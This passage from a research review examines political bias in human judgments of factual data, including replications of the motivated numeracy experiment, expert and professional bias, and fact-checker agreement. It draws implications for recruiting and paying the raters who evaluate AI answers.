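Gustafsson and colleagues report that the instructions reduced bias slightly and the percentages reduced it substantially. Their statistical test detected a reduction only for the percentages, but the gap roughly halved after the instructions too, so the contrast is less stark. Only about 165 people read the political table in each experiment, some 40 in each row, so the estimates of the gaps and of the difference between them are imprecise.

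The clearest change was among high scorers reading data they would not have liked. Their accuracy doubled from 31% to 62% when the table included the percentages. The written explanation contained the same numbers, but the researchers suspect that many participants skipped it and kept relying on their beliefs. With the percentages in the table, participants only had to see that 84% is more than 75%.

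The experiments had no group that answered twice without help, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same problem twice. Earlier attempts had mixed results. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who chose counts that made the difference between the groups more obvious. People made fewer mistakes, but the bias barely shrank, perhaps because they still had to turn the counts into proportions. In another, Dieckmann and colleagues gave people a forecast that a law on carrying guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Gun supporters tended to think the high numbers were more likely, and opponents the low ones. A picture showing that the middle of the range was most likely greatly reduced this tendency.

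Yu and Opfer tried a visual aid on the original gun-ban problem. They drew the cities with a ban and the cities without one as two lines of equal length, and shaded each line green for the share where crime fell and red for the share where it rose. Readers could then compare lengths instead of dividing. Of people who saw the lines first, 56% read the data correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw the table. People also seemed to learn from the lines, since those who had already seen them read the table correctly 50% of the time.

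The lines did not reduce bias. They helped about as much on skin cream as on guns, and as much with data that fitted people's prior attitudes as with data that did not. This counts against the simplest version of the limited-effort explanation, in which any aid that makes raters more accurate should also narrow the political gap. The lines may have been harder to read than printed percentages, since 44% of readers still got the answer wrong. The two teams also measured bias differently, one by a scale of authoritarian attitudes and the other by opinions about guns, so a single experiment with both aids would compare them more fairly.

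### Appeals to the value of accuracy

The accuracy message that worked in 2008 cost nothing and would be easy to add to any set of instructions. In *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief*, Stagnaro, Pink and colleagues (2023) tried a more elaborate appeal on 2,009 conservative Republicans. Half read an essay called "Truth, an American Value", which quoted the Bible, presented accuracy as a matter of patriotism, respect for authority and purity, and urged readers to accept true information that helped their opponents. The other half read about the history of neckties.

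All participants then rated the accuracy of 20 political headlines on a four-point scale. Half of the headlines were true and half leaned right. Readers of the truth essay said afterwards that they valued accuracy about 2 points more out of 100, but their headline ratings did not change. Belief in false right-leaning headlines was 0.015 points lower and belief in true left-leaning ones 0.008 points lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

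People who said they valued accuracy were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that something else, such as a habit of concentrating, could make people both value accuracy and judge well, in which case getting people to value accuracy more would not by itself improve their judgments. Readers may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or may have sincerely wanted to be accurate but lacked the knowledge.

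The two appeals differed in whether people needed them to understand the task. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, partisans who saw no appeal gave some answers as opinions, and the appeal told people that the question was about facts. Stagnaro and colleagues asked everyone how accurate each headline was, so participants already knew what kind of answer to give. An appeal can correct a misunderstanding about the task, but it can change little when raters are already trying to be right.

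### Instructions, time and pay in rating work

Instructions should say that a question has a right answer and ask for that answer. This takes little effort and removes the bias that arises when raters treat a factual rating as a vote. Most paid raters probably understand this already, so the gain may be small. A "can't tell" option could help when raters know they don't know a fact, although results for the safe answer in Stein and colleagues' third study suggest that raters will often not use it on unfamiliar claims.

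More specific instructions have better support. For a gun-law answer that cites raw counts, a company could require raters to look for an outside source and compare rates before giving a verdict. Gustafsson and colleagues' results suggest going further and putting the rates on the rating page, because many people won't follow a written method. Someone other than the AI system under test should calculate the rates, because a percentage would make an answer easier to understand, and so easier to believe, even if the percentage were wrong.

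Research takes time, and paying raters per rating discourages them from doing it. Raters can reuse links that an earlier group found for the same answer, which saves time but loses some accuracy. This helps most when many people rate each answer, and less in preference training, where a project may collect only one or two ratings per answer.

A company can only pay a bonus for accuracy where it already has a reference answer, which in practice means on test questions mixed in with the real work. A bonus of ten cents a claim reduced bias about as much as one of $1.50, so there seems to be little reason to pay large bonuses. On contested questions, large bonuses could also train raters to give the company's answer even where it is out of date. Paying raters for the time a search takes avoids this problem, because they earn the same whichever answer the evidence supports.

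## Do better reasoners show more political bias?

A company that wants better ratings could also test applicants' reasoning when hiring. The gun-ban experiment raised the concern that such a test might select more partisan raters. Kahan and colleagues' claim, motivated numeracy, has two parts, and the first can be true without the second. The first is that people read a table more accurately when its result suits their politics, and the second is that this gap is wider among more numerate people.

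### Attempts to repeat the gun-ban experiment

Kahan and the psychologist Ellen Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 and got the same result. Other researchers changed the topic, the country or both. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, gave Australians data on the risks of climate change and also found motivated numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured their own side, but not that numerate people did so more. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, got a similar result with a table about immigration policy. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, planned their analysis in advance, which keeps researchers from picking the analysis that gives the most striking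 result.

The table adds four studies that later researchers often cite: Baker and colleagues (2020), Lind and colleagues (2022), Strömbäck and colleagues (2021), and Guay and Johnston (2022).

| Study | Participants and topic | Wider gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans; gun ban | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians; climate change | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | Task modelled on the original | No |
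| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 Mechanical Turk users; guns, Obamacare, welfare, climate change | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British; immigration | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedes; refugees | No |
| Persson and colleagues | Repeat of the original, registered in advance | Mixed |
| Strömbäck and colleagues; Guay and Johnston | Two further experiments on politically motivated reasoning | Mixed |

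Researchers disagree about which studies replicated the motivated numeracy effect. Connor and colleagues (2020) counted four earlier studies as successful replications, including one by Washburn and Skitka and one by Khanna and Sood. A later tally by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, the source of most of the table's verdicts, leaves out those two and names only Nurse and Grant as an independent success. The disagreement is partly about what the term means. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect" although they found no greater polarization among their most numerate participants, so they seem to use the term for the political gap alone.

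In most of these experiments, participants read data more accurately when it suited their views. Gustafsson and colleagues report that participants in Lind and colleagues' study read the refugee table correctly 69.3% of the time when it suited their views and 50.5% of the time when it did not.

Some of the failed replications are weak evidence, however. Connor and colleagues planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746. They also had every participant spend about ten minutes researching the topic before seeing the table, which Kahan's participants did not do.

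Baker and colleagues mistakenly designed their tables so that comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer, whereas that shortcut misled people in the original study. Their experiment therefore couldn't test whether numerate people stop thinking when their first impression is welcome but false. Unlike the original, though, it included uncongenial data that people could interpret correctly at a glance. People still did worse on those tables than on congenial ones, whatever their numeracy. Some may have answered from their beliefs about guns or welfare rather than from the table, which takes no skill with numbers.

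### Kahan and Peters's objection to convenience samples

In *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*, Kahan and Peters replied to the early failed replications. They argued that the effect can be found only in a large, representative sample of Americans, and that critics had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

This objection has some merit. Of Baker and colleagues' participants, 51% called themselves liberal and 29% conservative, and on average they were more numerate than the people in Kahan's study. Having few conservatives and few weak reasoners in a sample makes it hard to see how the gap between the two sides changes with skill. But the objection also applies to Nurse and Grant's study, the one independent success, whose sample was smaller than Baker's, Connor's or Lind's.

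### A test on a national probability sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer the objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits members at random from a national list of households instead of taking volunteers. Before starting, they checked with a co-author of the original study that such a sample would answer the criticism.

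In January 2022, 2,355 people took part, about twice as many as in the original. Each was randomly given one of five topics that had divided Democrats and Republicans in earlier tests: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The table used Kahan's counts, so the same shortcuts led to the wrong answer.

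People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better. To see whether skill changed the political gap, Stagnaro and colleagues estimated a model that amounts to this:

accuracy = a + b × congenial + n × numeracy + k × (congenial × numeracy)

Here "congenial" is 1 if the right answer suits the reader's politics and 0 otherwise, and numeracy is measured from the average. In the model, b is the political gap at average numeracy, n is the gain from numeracy on uncongenial data, and k is how much the political gap grows with each unit of numeracy. Motivated numeracy requires n to be close to zero and k to be large.

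Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that more numerate people were more biased. Each unit of numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points on congenial tables and 11.0 on uncongenial ones. The estimated difference, k, was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point (P = 0.94). If the true difference were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 94% of the time.

An invented example shows how bias can persist when k is zero. Suppose raters of average numeracy read 55% of congenial tables correctly and 46% of uncongenial ones. Raters one unit better would get 66% and 57%, so the gap would still be nine points. Under motivated numeracy, they would have got about 66% and 46%, a gap of 20. The result therefore contradicts the claim that skill amplifies bias, but it doesn't show that skilled people are unbiased. If anything, politics accounts for a larger share of the errors that more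 capable raters still make. In the example, average raters make 1.2 times as many errors on uncongenial tables as on congenial ones, and the better raters make 1.26 times as many.

Stagnaro and colleagues' estimate and its P value imply a margin of error of roughly four to seven points per unit of numeracy. If the unit is one standard deviation, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the widening in the original experiment was about ten points per unit. The new data are hard to reconcile with a widening that large, but they are consistent with a much smaller one. So is the original experiment, whose margin of error extended almost to zero.

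Results for single topics are less certain, since only about 470 people saw each. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among people in the lower half of the numeracy scores and 2 points among those in the upper half. This is the reverse of Kahan's finding, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and it was not significant either (P = 0.069). With five topics, one leaning each way is about what chance would produce, so the gun control result is not good evidence that numeracy reduces bias about guns.

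Stagnaro and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs than on their party. People were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched what they already believed about the topic, and numeracy made no difference to this (P = 0.80). Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is some of the better evidence that identity matters beyond belief, though a short questionnaire can't record everything people believe about policing or taxes, so some of the remaining 8 points may come from beliefs it missed.

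### Analytic thinking and the news

Numeracy is only one kind of skill. Many researchers use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems like the bat-and-ball question that measures the habit of analytic thinking more than arithmetic.

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, the meta-analysis of American headline experiments, people with higher scores on this test were much better at telling true headlines from false ones (an effect of 0.66 on truth sensitivity, against an average sensitivity of 1.19). They were also more sceptical of headlines in general, but their willingness to accept a headline depended more on its politics. The effect of a politically congenial headline was 0.29 for a person with an average score and grew by 0.16 with each unit of analytic thinking. Stagnaro and colleagues did not find this amplification. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* describes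 it as robust but small, notes that large studies with representative samples have not found it, and advises caution.

A difference in the task may explain the conflict. A table contains everything needed to read it correctly, and a skilled reader who does the division will get the right answer. Someone reading a bare headline can only compare it with what they already know, and a person who has followed the news through one side's outlets will make that comparison carefully and still lean toward that side. If this is right, skill should amplify bias more when raters judge from memory than when they check a source. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

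Experiments on how people change their minds suggest the opposite of the headline result. In the work on Bayesian updating described earlier, Tappin and colleagues showed people political statements, such as a claim that average wages rose in Barack Obama's last four years as president. In the first of two studies, 501 participants estimated the chance that each of 16 statements was true, then saw "TRUE" or "FALSE", a signal they knew was right two times in three. "TRUE" should double the odds they give a statement and "FALSE" should halve them, whichever party the statement helps.

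People who scored higher on the reflection test ended up closer to the correct figure, and Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that they favoured their own party more than lower scorers did. But the signal was a single word, which gave skilled partisans no reasoning to criticise, whereas an AI answer comes with reasons and sources they can attack.

An earlier experiment by Kahan, published in 2013, did give people something to dispute. Participants took the reflection test and then judged whether it was a valid measure of open-minded thinking. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. Each side rated the test as more valid when told that its own members scored higher, and this effect was largest among high scorers. Prior beliefs could also produce this pattern.

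*Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a 2024 paper, separates the size of people's errors in reading climate data from the direction of those errors. More numerate people made smaller errors overall, but numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes skewed their errors in one direction. This agrees with Stagnaro and colleagues.

The survey results still need explaining. Tappin and colleagues list studies in which Americans with more education, science knowledge or analytic skill disagreed more along party lines about climate change, vaccines, fracking and evolution. If skilled people do not process evidence with more bias, the wider split must have another cause, such as how much they have read from their own side.

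### Education, and being sure of one's own side

In *When politics trumps truth*, Stanford psychologists Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024) report the largest bias of any study here. They surveyed supporters and opponents of Donald Trump in 2020. Each participant rated 16 headlines from 1 (not at all likely to be true) to 5 (extremely likely). Eight headlines were about Trump, some real and some invented for the study, including one in which he beat a chess grandmaster. The other eight were included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers explored one sample's answers, wrote down their predictions and tested them on a larger sample.

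In the larger sample, people rated headlines that suited their view of Trump 1.17 points higher than headlines that did not, but rated real headlines only 0.51 points higher than fake ones. They therefore believed fake headlines that suited their view more than real ones that did not, by about 0.65 points. Schwalbe and colleagues call this concordance-over-truth bias. The table gives its size in standard deviations, based on figures from their supplement.

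| Group | Larger sample | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low analytic thinking | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| High analytic thinking | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| No bachelor's degree | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The bias appears in every row, but it does not rise or fall steadily with education. People with advanced degrees were the most biased education group in one sample and the least biased in the other, though with only 97 and 54 of them, the figures could vary this much by chance. The meta-analysis also found that education made little difference. More educated people were not reliably better at telling true headlines from false (0.07, with a range from 0.00 to 0.13), and they were slightly more likely to call any headline true.

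In Schwalbe and colleagues' signal detection analysis, people who scored high on analytic thinking showed more partisan bias than those who scored low. The coefficients imply a bias of about 0.81 for high scorers and 0.60 for low scorers in the larger sample, and 0.78 and 0.60 in the smaller one. Each person saw only two headlines of each kind, so these figures are not comparable with those from other studies, but the difference between high and low scorers appeared in both samples.

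Better reasoners were more accurate chiefly when the truth suited their politics. In the smaller sample, people who scored higher on analytic thinking were better at telling real congenial headlines from fake uncongenial ones (a correlation of 0.13), but analytic thinking had no relation to telling real uncongenial headlines from fake congenial ones. The difference between the two correlations was of borderline statistical significance in that sample. A rater in preference training faces the second task whenever the correct answer goes against their politics and the incorrect one supports them, and analytic thinking did not help with that task here.

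The belief that one's own political side is more objective than the other predicted bias better than schooling or skill did. Stanford University reports that the people most confident in their side's lack of bias were the most biased. This held after the researchers allowed for how strongly people felt about Trump. It is unclear which causes which. Thinking their side is objective could lead people to trust its claims, or repeatedly finding its claims believable could lead them to conclude that it is objective.

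The study's design partly explains the size of the bias. Geoffrey Cohen, the senior author, points out that earlier studies used existing headlines, often showed the source and told people what the study was about. Every political headline in this study was also about one man, whom participants supported or opposed. Nine of the twelve fake headlines were about his character, while all the real ones were about his record in office. People rating an answer about unemployment figures have less reason to be angry, so they may show less bias.

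### Screening raters with reasoning tests

Companies can test applicants' reasoning without much fear of making their ratings more partisan. The best study of how people read tables of data found that more numerate people read them more accurately, and that their advantage was as large for results that went against their politics as for results that supported them. For short claims judged from memory, the evidence doesn't rule out a somewhat wider political gap among better reasoners, but a company that requires raters to look things up has less reason to worry about it.

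Testing applicants is a better way to choose raters than relying on degrees. Most of the WebGPT contractors had a degree, but nothing in the headline studies suggests that it made them better at spotting false claims or less inclined to favour their own side. The reflection test predicts accuracy much better than a degree does, though applicants may have already seen its well-known bat-and-ball problem.

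A high numeracy score does not show that a rater is politically neutral. Stagnaro and colleagues' figures suggest that if a company hires people one unit above average in numeracy, accuracy on a table like the one they used will rise by about 11 points, but the nine-point political gap will not change.

Detecting the bias requires a separate test in which people rate answers to contested questions, with both correct and incorrect answers favoring each side. The test gives only a rough estimate for any one person, so it is better for measuring how a whole workforce leans than for deciding which applicants to reject. Asking applicants how objective they think their own side is would be quicker, but anyone who wanted the job could guess which reply would help them get it. Schwalbe and colleagues' participants had no job at stake when they answered.

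## Do subject experts and trained professionals show less political bias?

Subject expertise belongs to one field, unlike the general skills that numeracy and reflection tests measure, and it may affect political bias differently. A criminologist who rates an answer about a gun law knows which comparisons between states mislead and which studies have held up. That knowledge could keep their attention on the evidence, or it could give them better arguments for what they already believed. Experts also supply many of the reference answers used to score everyone else, so a political lean among them would affect those scores as well as their own ratings.

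### Judges and lawyers within their own field

The strongest evidence that training protects judgment from political bias comes from Kahan, who otherwise expects capable reasoners to be the most polarized. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) compared 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers and 284 law students with 800 members of the public. Participants imagined they were judges and ruled on two cases that depended on how they interpreted an ambiguous law.

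In the littering case, a law forbade leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it while building a border fence.

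In the disclosure case, participants decided whether ignorance of the law was a defence for a police officer who had leaked confidential information. He had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant was hiding membership of a group opposed to its work. Some participants read that the centre offered abortions, and others that it was religious and advised against abortion.

The identity of the defendants or the centre had no bearing on what the law meant. If a group's rulings changed with that detail, the change therefore reflected the group's values, and the researchers could measure it without deciding which ruling was correct. Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists said that the aid workers had broken the littering law, and 41% said so of the fence builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% said so of the aid workers and 74% of the fence builders.

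The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their cultural values than when it went against them. The estimates come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Group | Littering case | Disclosure case | Average (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 (±14) |
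| Judges | −6 | −5 | −5 (±12) |

Most judges and lawyers, whatever their values, ruled that the officer had broken the law and that the water containers were not debris. The results for judges were 20 times more consistent with no bias than with a bias of 10 points, but less than three times more consistent with no bias than with a bias of 5 points, so a small bias is still possible. The margin for lawyers extends to 16 points, so the study shows that they were less biased than the public but not that they were neutral.

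The same people also rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming and marijuana legalization. Here judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines much as the public did, so their training protected them from bias only when they were doing legal work.

General reasoning skill can't account for this pattern. Kahan and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which state judges averaged 1.23 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the public, yet judges remained divided on climate change. The researchers instead credit a habit of perception that professionals develop through practice. A lawyer learns to notice the legally relevant features of a case, much as a strong chess player notices the important features of a position without searching every move, or an experienced doctor forms a sensible first list of diagnoses. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this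 ability in lawyers "situation sense".

Whether the finding extends to factual questions depends on how similar rating facts is to deciding legal cases. Judges learn to disregard who the parties are, and the study's political cue was the identity of the parties. When a criminologist rates a claim that background checks reduce homicides, the politics lies in the claim itself, and no professional rule requires criminologists to ignore what a study found. Kahan and colleagues also describe professional perception as something that people calibrate by reviewing their successes and failures, but a researcher may wait years to learn whether a conclusion about gun laws was right.

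An earlier experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, suggests that even judges' resistance to political bias has a limit. Judges' politics did not influence whether they would admit evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, but did predict whether they found the death penalty constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that the constitutional question properly calls for moral judgment, so differences there are not bias. Professional resistance to bias then covers questions where the profession agrees on which reasons are relevant.

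This suggests matching raters closely to the questions they judge. A lawyer may be a good judge of what a gun law says but as partisan as anyone else about whether it worked. If Google did stop Gemini's raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise, as news reports said, it gave up whatever protection against bias their training could offer on those prompts.

### Experts judging other people's work

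Economists' work is closer than judges' to rating factual answers, because economists regularly assess claims about what policies do. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran an online experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries evaluated statements by prominent economists on various topics. Without telling participants, they randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to one from a different and less mainstream school, or to no one.

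Economists agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream person. The blog post *The economic mainstream is biased. Who'd have thought it?* (Tax Research UK, 2019) quotes this result and another from the same participants, 82% of whom said one should consider only a statement's content and not its author's views. Many of them evidently did not follow this principle when rating the statements.

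A source's name can be legitimate evidence, as the earlier example of trust in left-leaning and right-leaning institutes showed. Javdani and Chang tested whether economists were using names this way and concluded that they were not, in part because changing or removing the source did not affect how confident economists were in their evaluations. If the name had been useful evidence, they should have been less confident without it. The names also affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as other economists, although specialists should need such a hint least. Economists of different political orientations responded very differently to the names.

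These results suggest that subject expertise didn't protect economists from the influence of the source, but they don't show that the influence was purely political. Javdani and Chang allow for a bias towards authority as well as ideology, and a mainstream name carries prestige that has little to do with left and right. Participants were also rating their agreement, which can include approval of a statement's values as well as belief in its facts.

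Experiments on peer review avoid the problem of prestige by varying only a study's conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In a classic experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript comparing the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building with that of other students. The two versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a more recent experiment by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers judged a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. They rated the same study design as better when the conclusion supported left-liberal views.

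The reviewers' task in these experiments was very close to that of a rater judging whether a study supports an AI system's claim. They were trained to assess methods, and the methods did not change. As with Koehler's scientists, prior beliefs could explain the findings without any group loyalty, although a surprising conclusion is a better reason to doubt a study's result than to rate its design lower.

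### Politics in the results that experts produce

Reference answers often depend on published research, so a political lean could also enter before anyone rates them. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) trained a computer program to recognise economists' political leanings from phrases in their academic articles. They trained it on economists whose political behaviour they could observe, checked that it worked on others, and then used it to estimate the leanings of the rest of the profession.

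In a 2017 draft, Jelveh and colleagues reported that these leanings correlated with the size of the elasticities economists published. An elasticity measures how strongly one thing responds to another, such as how much less people work when taxes rise. The larger that response, the more costly a tax increase looks. According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, the differences appeared even among economists estimating the same quantity.

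The correlation could have at least three explanations. Economists may choose methods that give them the answer they favour, or their findings about how much harm taxes do may have changed their politics. The 2017 draft also found that economists of different leanings sort themselves into different fields, departments and methods, and a method may produce high or low estimates whoever uses it. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the American central bank, finds some reassurance in an early version of the research, which found no link between journal editors' politics and the politics of the articles they published.

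Giving many teams the same data and the same question can come closer to isolating the first explanation. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke did this with 158 researchers in 71 teams, who tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

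The organisers had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had compared teams that made the same modelling choices, so it would miss any effect that politics had through those choices. When Borjas and Breznau dropped that restriction and adjusted for team size, skill, experience and academic discipline, teams that favoured immigration produced higher estimates than teams that opposed it. The difference was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd. Five modelling decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

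Before the adjustments, however, the average estimates were close together, at 0.014 for teams in favour, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams opposed. The result became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced the large result to how Borjas and Breznau had coded those disciplines, which effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected what they consider an error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

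Stats and Society's blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains why the coding mattered. The adjustment compares teams within a disciplinary category, and each of the four teams was the only one in its category, so they contributed nothing to the estimate. The post also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's wider check, in which 81 of 84 versions of the analysis showed no significant effect of ideology. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), and say their original paper already acknowledged the limits of a small sample.

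The claim that politics shaped these estimates is therefore weak. Politics may still have had a modest effect, which the data could easily miss because few teams opposed immigration. A reader of the *Stats and Society* post also noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare, so it is unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want.

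The spread of results matters for reference answers even if politics had no part in it. No two teams made the same major decisions or arrived at the same numbers. If a company had scored raters against one team's answer, another team of experts would have shared some of the disagreements counted as the raters' errors.

### Physicians and politicized medicine

American physicians are politically divided. According to *Physician activism in American politics*, campaign contributions show that the profession shifted over three decades from a large Republican majority to two opposed blocs, with Democrats slightly ahead. Younger physicians lean further left. Among physicians registered to vote in Florida, 58% of 1960 graduates were Republicans and 24% were Democrats, compared with 24% and 41% of 2012 graduates.

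In 2016, the political scientist Eitan Hersh and the psychiatrist Matthew Goldenberg tested whether these loyalties affect doctors' medical judgments. They matched primary care physicians to voter registration records and asked Democrats and Republicans to assess nine hypothetical patients. Three of the cases involved politicized issues: marijuana, abortion and storing guns at home. The two groups differed substantially on those three cases, both in how serious they considered the problem and in what they would do about it, but not on the other six.

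The physicians' results count against a simple reading of the study of judges, that training protects professionals from bias in their own work, since the physicians were doing the work they had trained for. Some of the difference in their judgments may come from values, because how much a doctor should worry about a patient's past abortion is partly a moral question. The politicized cases may also be at the edge of medical training. Doctors can measure whether a treatment lowers blood pressure, but they rarely find out whether advising a parent to lock up a gun prevented any harm.

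Treating COVID-19 was central to critical care physicians' work, yet in 2023 Joel Levin and colleagues found that political ideology predicted their beliefs about treatments, as it did laypeople's. They also ran experiments in which people assessed scientific evidence about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that had become a conservative cause. Partisans judged the same evidence differently when they knew which drug it concerned than when the researchers withheld the name. This doesn't prove that loyalty changed their judgments, because the name could also have reminded them of other trials they had read.

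Physicians' views on health policy are less direct evidence about factual ratings. *The doctor vote* reports a survey in which conservative physicians were less likely than others to support a national health plan, but people can agree on what such a plan would do and still disagree about whether they want it.

### Scientists, journalists and paid raters on the same articles

Few studies have given experts and paid raters the same task. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 49 journalism and media students, 26 workers from the freelance website Upwork, three climate scientists and three journalists to rate the credibility of the same 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, which produced 4,050 ratings. The researchers chose climate science because specialists agree about it, so disagreement in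 the ratings would not simply reflect a dispute in the field.

The average rating from about 15 students or 15 Upwork workers had a correlation of 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists'. The same raters therefore appeared better when they were judged against journalists.

The experts' written reasons suggest why. Scientists emphasised the accuracy of an article's claims and the evidence behind them, while journalists emphasised the publication's reputation and professional standards. Someone without scientific training can more easily recognise a respected newspaper than a sound climate model. But outlets also have political reputations, and a rater who judges an article by its publisher may be swayed by them, much as the names swayed participants in Javdani and Chang's experiment.

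Raters who were not Democrats disagreed more with the experts, as did raters with less education. Given the strong scientific consensus on climate, these raters were probably mistaken more often. But the study measured credibility, which includes trust in an outlet as well as the truth of its claims, so part of the gap may reflect different views of the press. The student group leaned liberal, and there were only 75 students and paid workers, so the estimate for non-Democrats is based on few people.

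Students and paid workers agreed more closely with the experts on opinion pieces and on articles from left-leaning publications. The scientists and journalists also agreed more with each other on those articles. When experts disagreed more about an article, so did everyone else, which suggests that some articles were harder to judge. With only three experts of each kind, one unusual opinion could shift the expert standard considerably.

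Correlation also misses some forms of bias. If raters scored every article one point lower than the journalists did, the correlation would still be perfect. To detect a shifted acceptance threshold, a company has to compare the levels of the ratings as well as their order.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers specialize in judging contested claims, and much of the research on political bias uses their verdicts as reference answers. In a 2018 comparison of PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, the political scientist Chloe Lim found that the two seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those one of them might rate half true.

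In 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues reported closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site. After allowing for small differences in rating, they found conflicting verdicts on only one of the 749 claims that both sites had checked. That allowance helps explain why Lim found more disagreement, much of which disappears if "false" and "mostly false" count as the same verdict.

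Individual journalists agree less than these published verdicts might suggest. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, a group of ordinary raters predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists did, which could not have happened if journalists nearly always agreed.

Agreement between fact-checkers shows that they are consistent, but not that they are neutral, because organisations that recruit similar people and consult similar sources may share a political lean. Disagreement between them suggests that a reference answer is uncertain. Researchers who convert a fact-checker's "half true" into a firm "incorrect" wrongly count some sensible ratings as errors.

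### When the reference answer leans

A fair rater can look biased if the reference answers lean left or right. In a hypothetical test, 100 claims favour the left and 100 favour the right, and half of each group are true. The experts who supply the reference answers are mostly right but lean left, so they mark 10 false left-wing claims as true and 10 true right-wing claims as false. The table shows how three raters would score against these answers. The left-leaning rater makes the same mistakes as the experts, and the right-leaning rater makes as many mistakes in the opposite direction.

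| Rater | Left-wing claims accepted | Right-wing claims accepted | Judged correctly in fact | Match with the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Leans left | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Leans right | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90% | 80% |

The rater who is always correct scores lower than the one who shares the experts' lean. The correct rater's apparent errors all involve rejecting left-wing claims that the experts accepted or accepting right-wing claims that they rejected, so anyone who trusted the reference answers would conclude that this rater leaned right. The two biased raters are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 20 points. If the company kept only the raters with the highest scores, it would gradually build a workforce that leaned the way its experts did.

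The gap between the two biased raters, like Stein and colleagues' measure of bias, doesn't depend on the reference answers, so comparing the raters with each other avoids part of the problem. But the gap doesn't show which rater is further from the truth.

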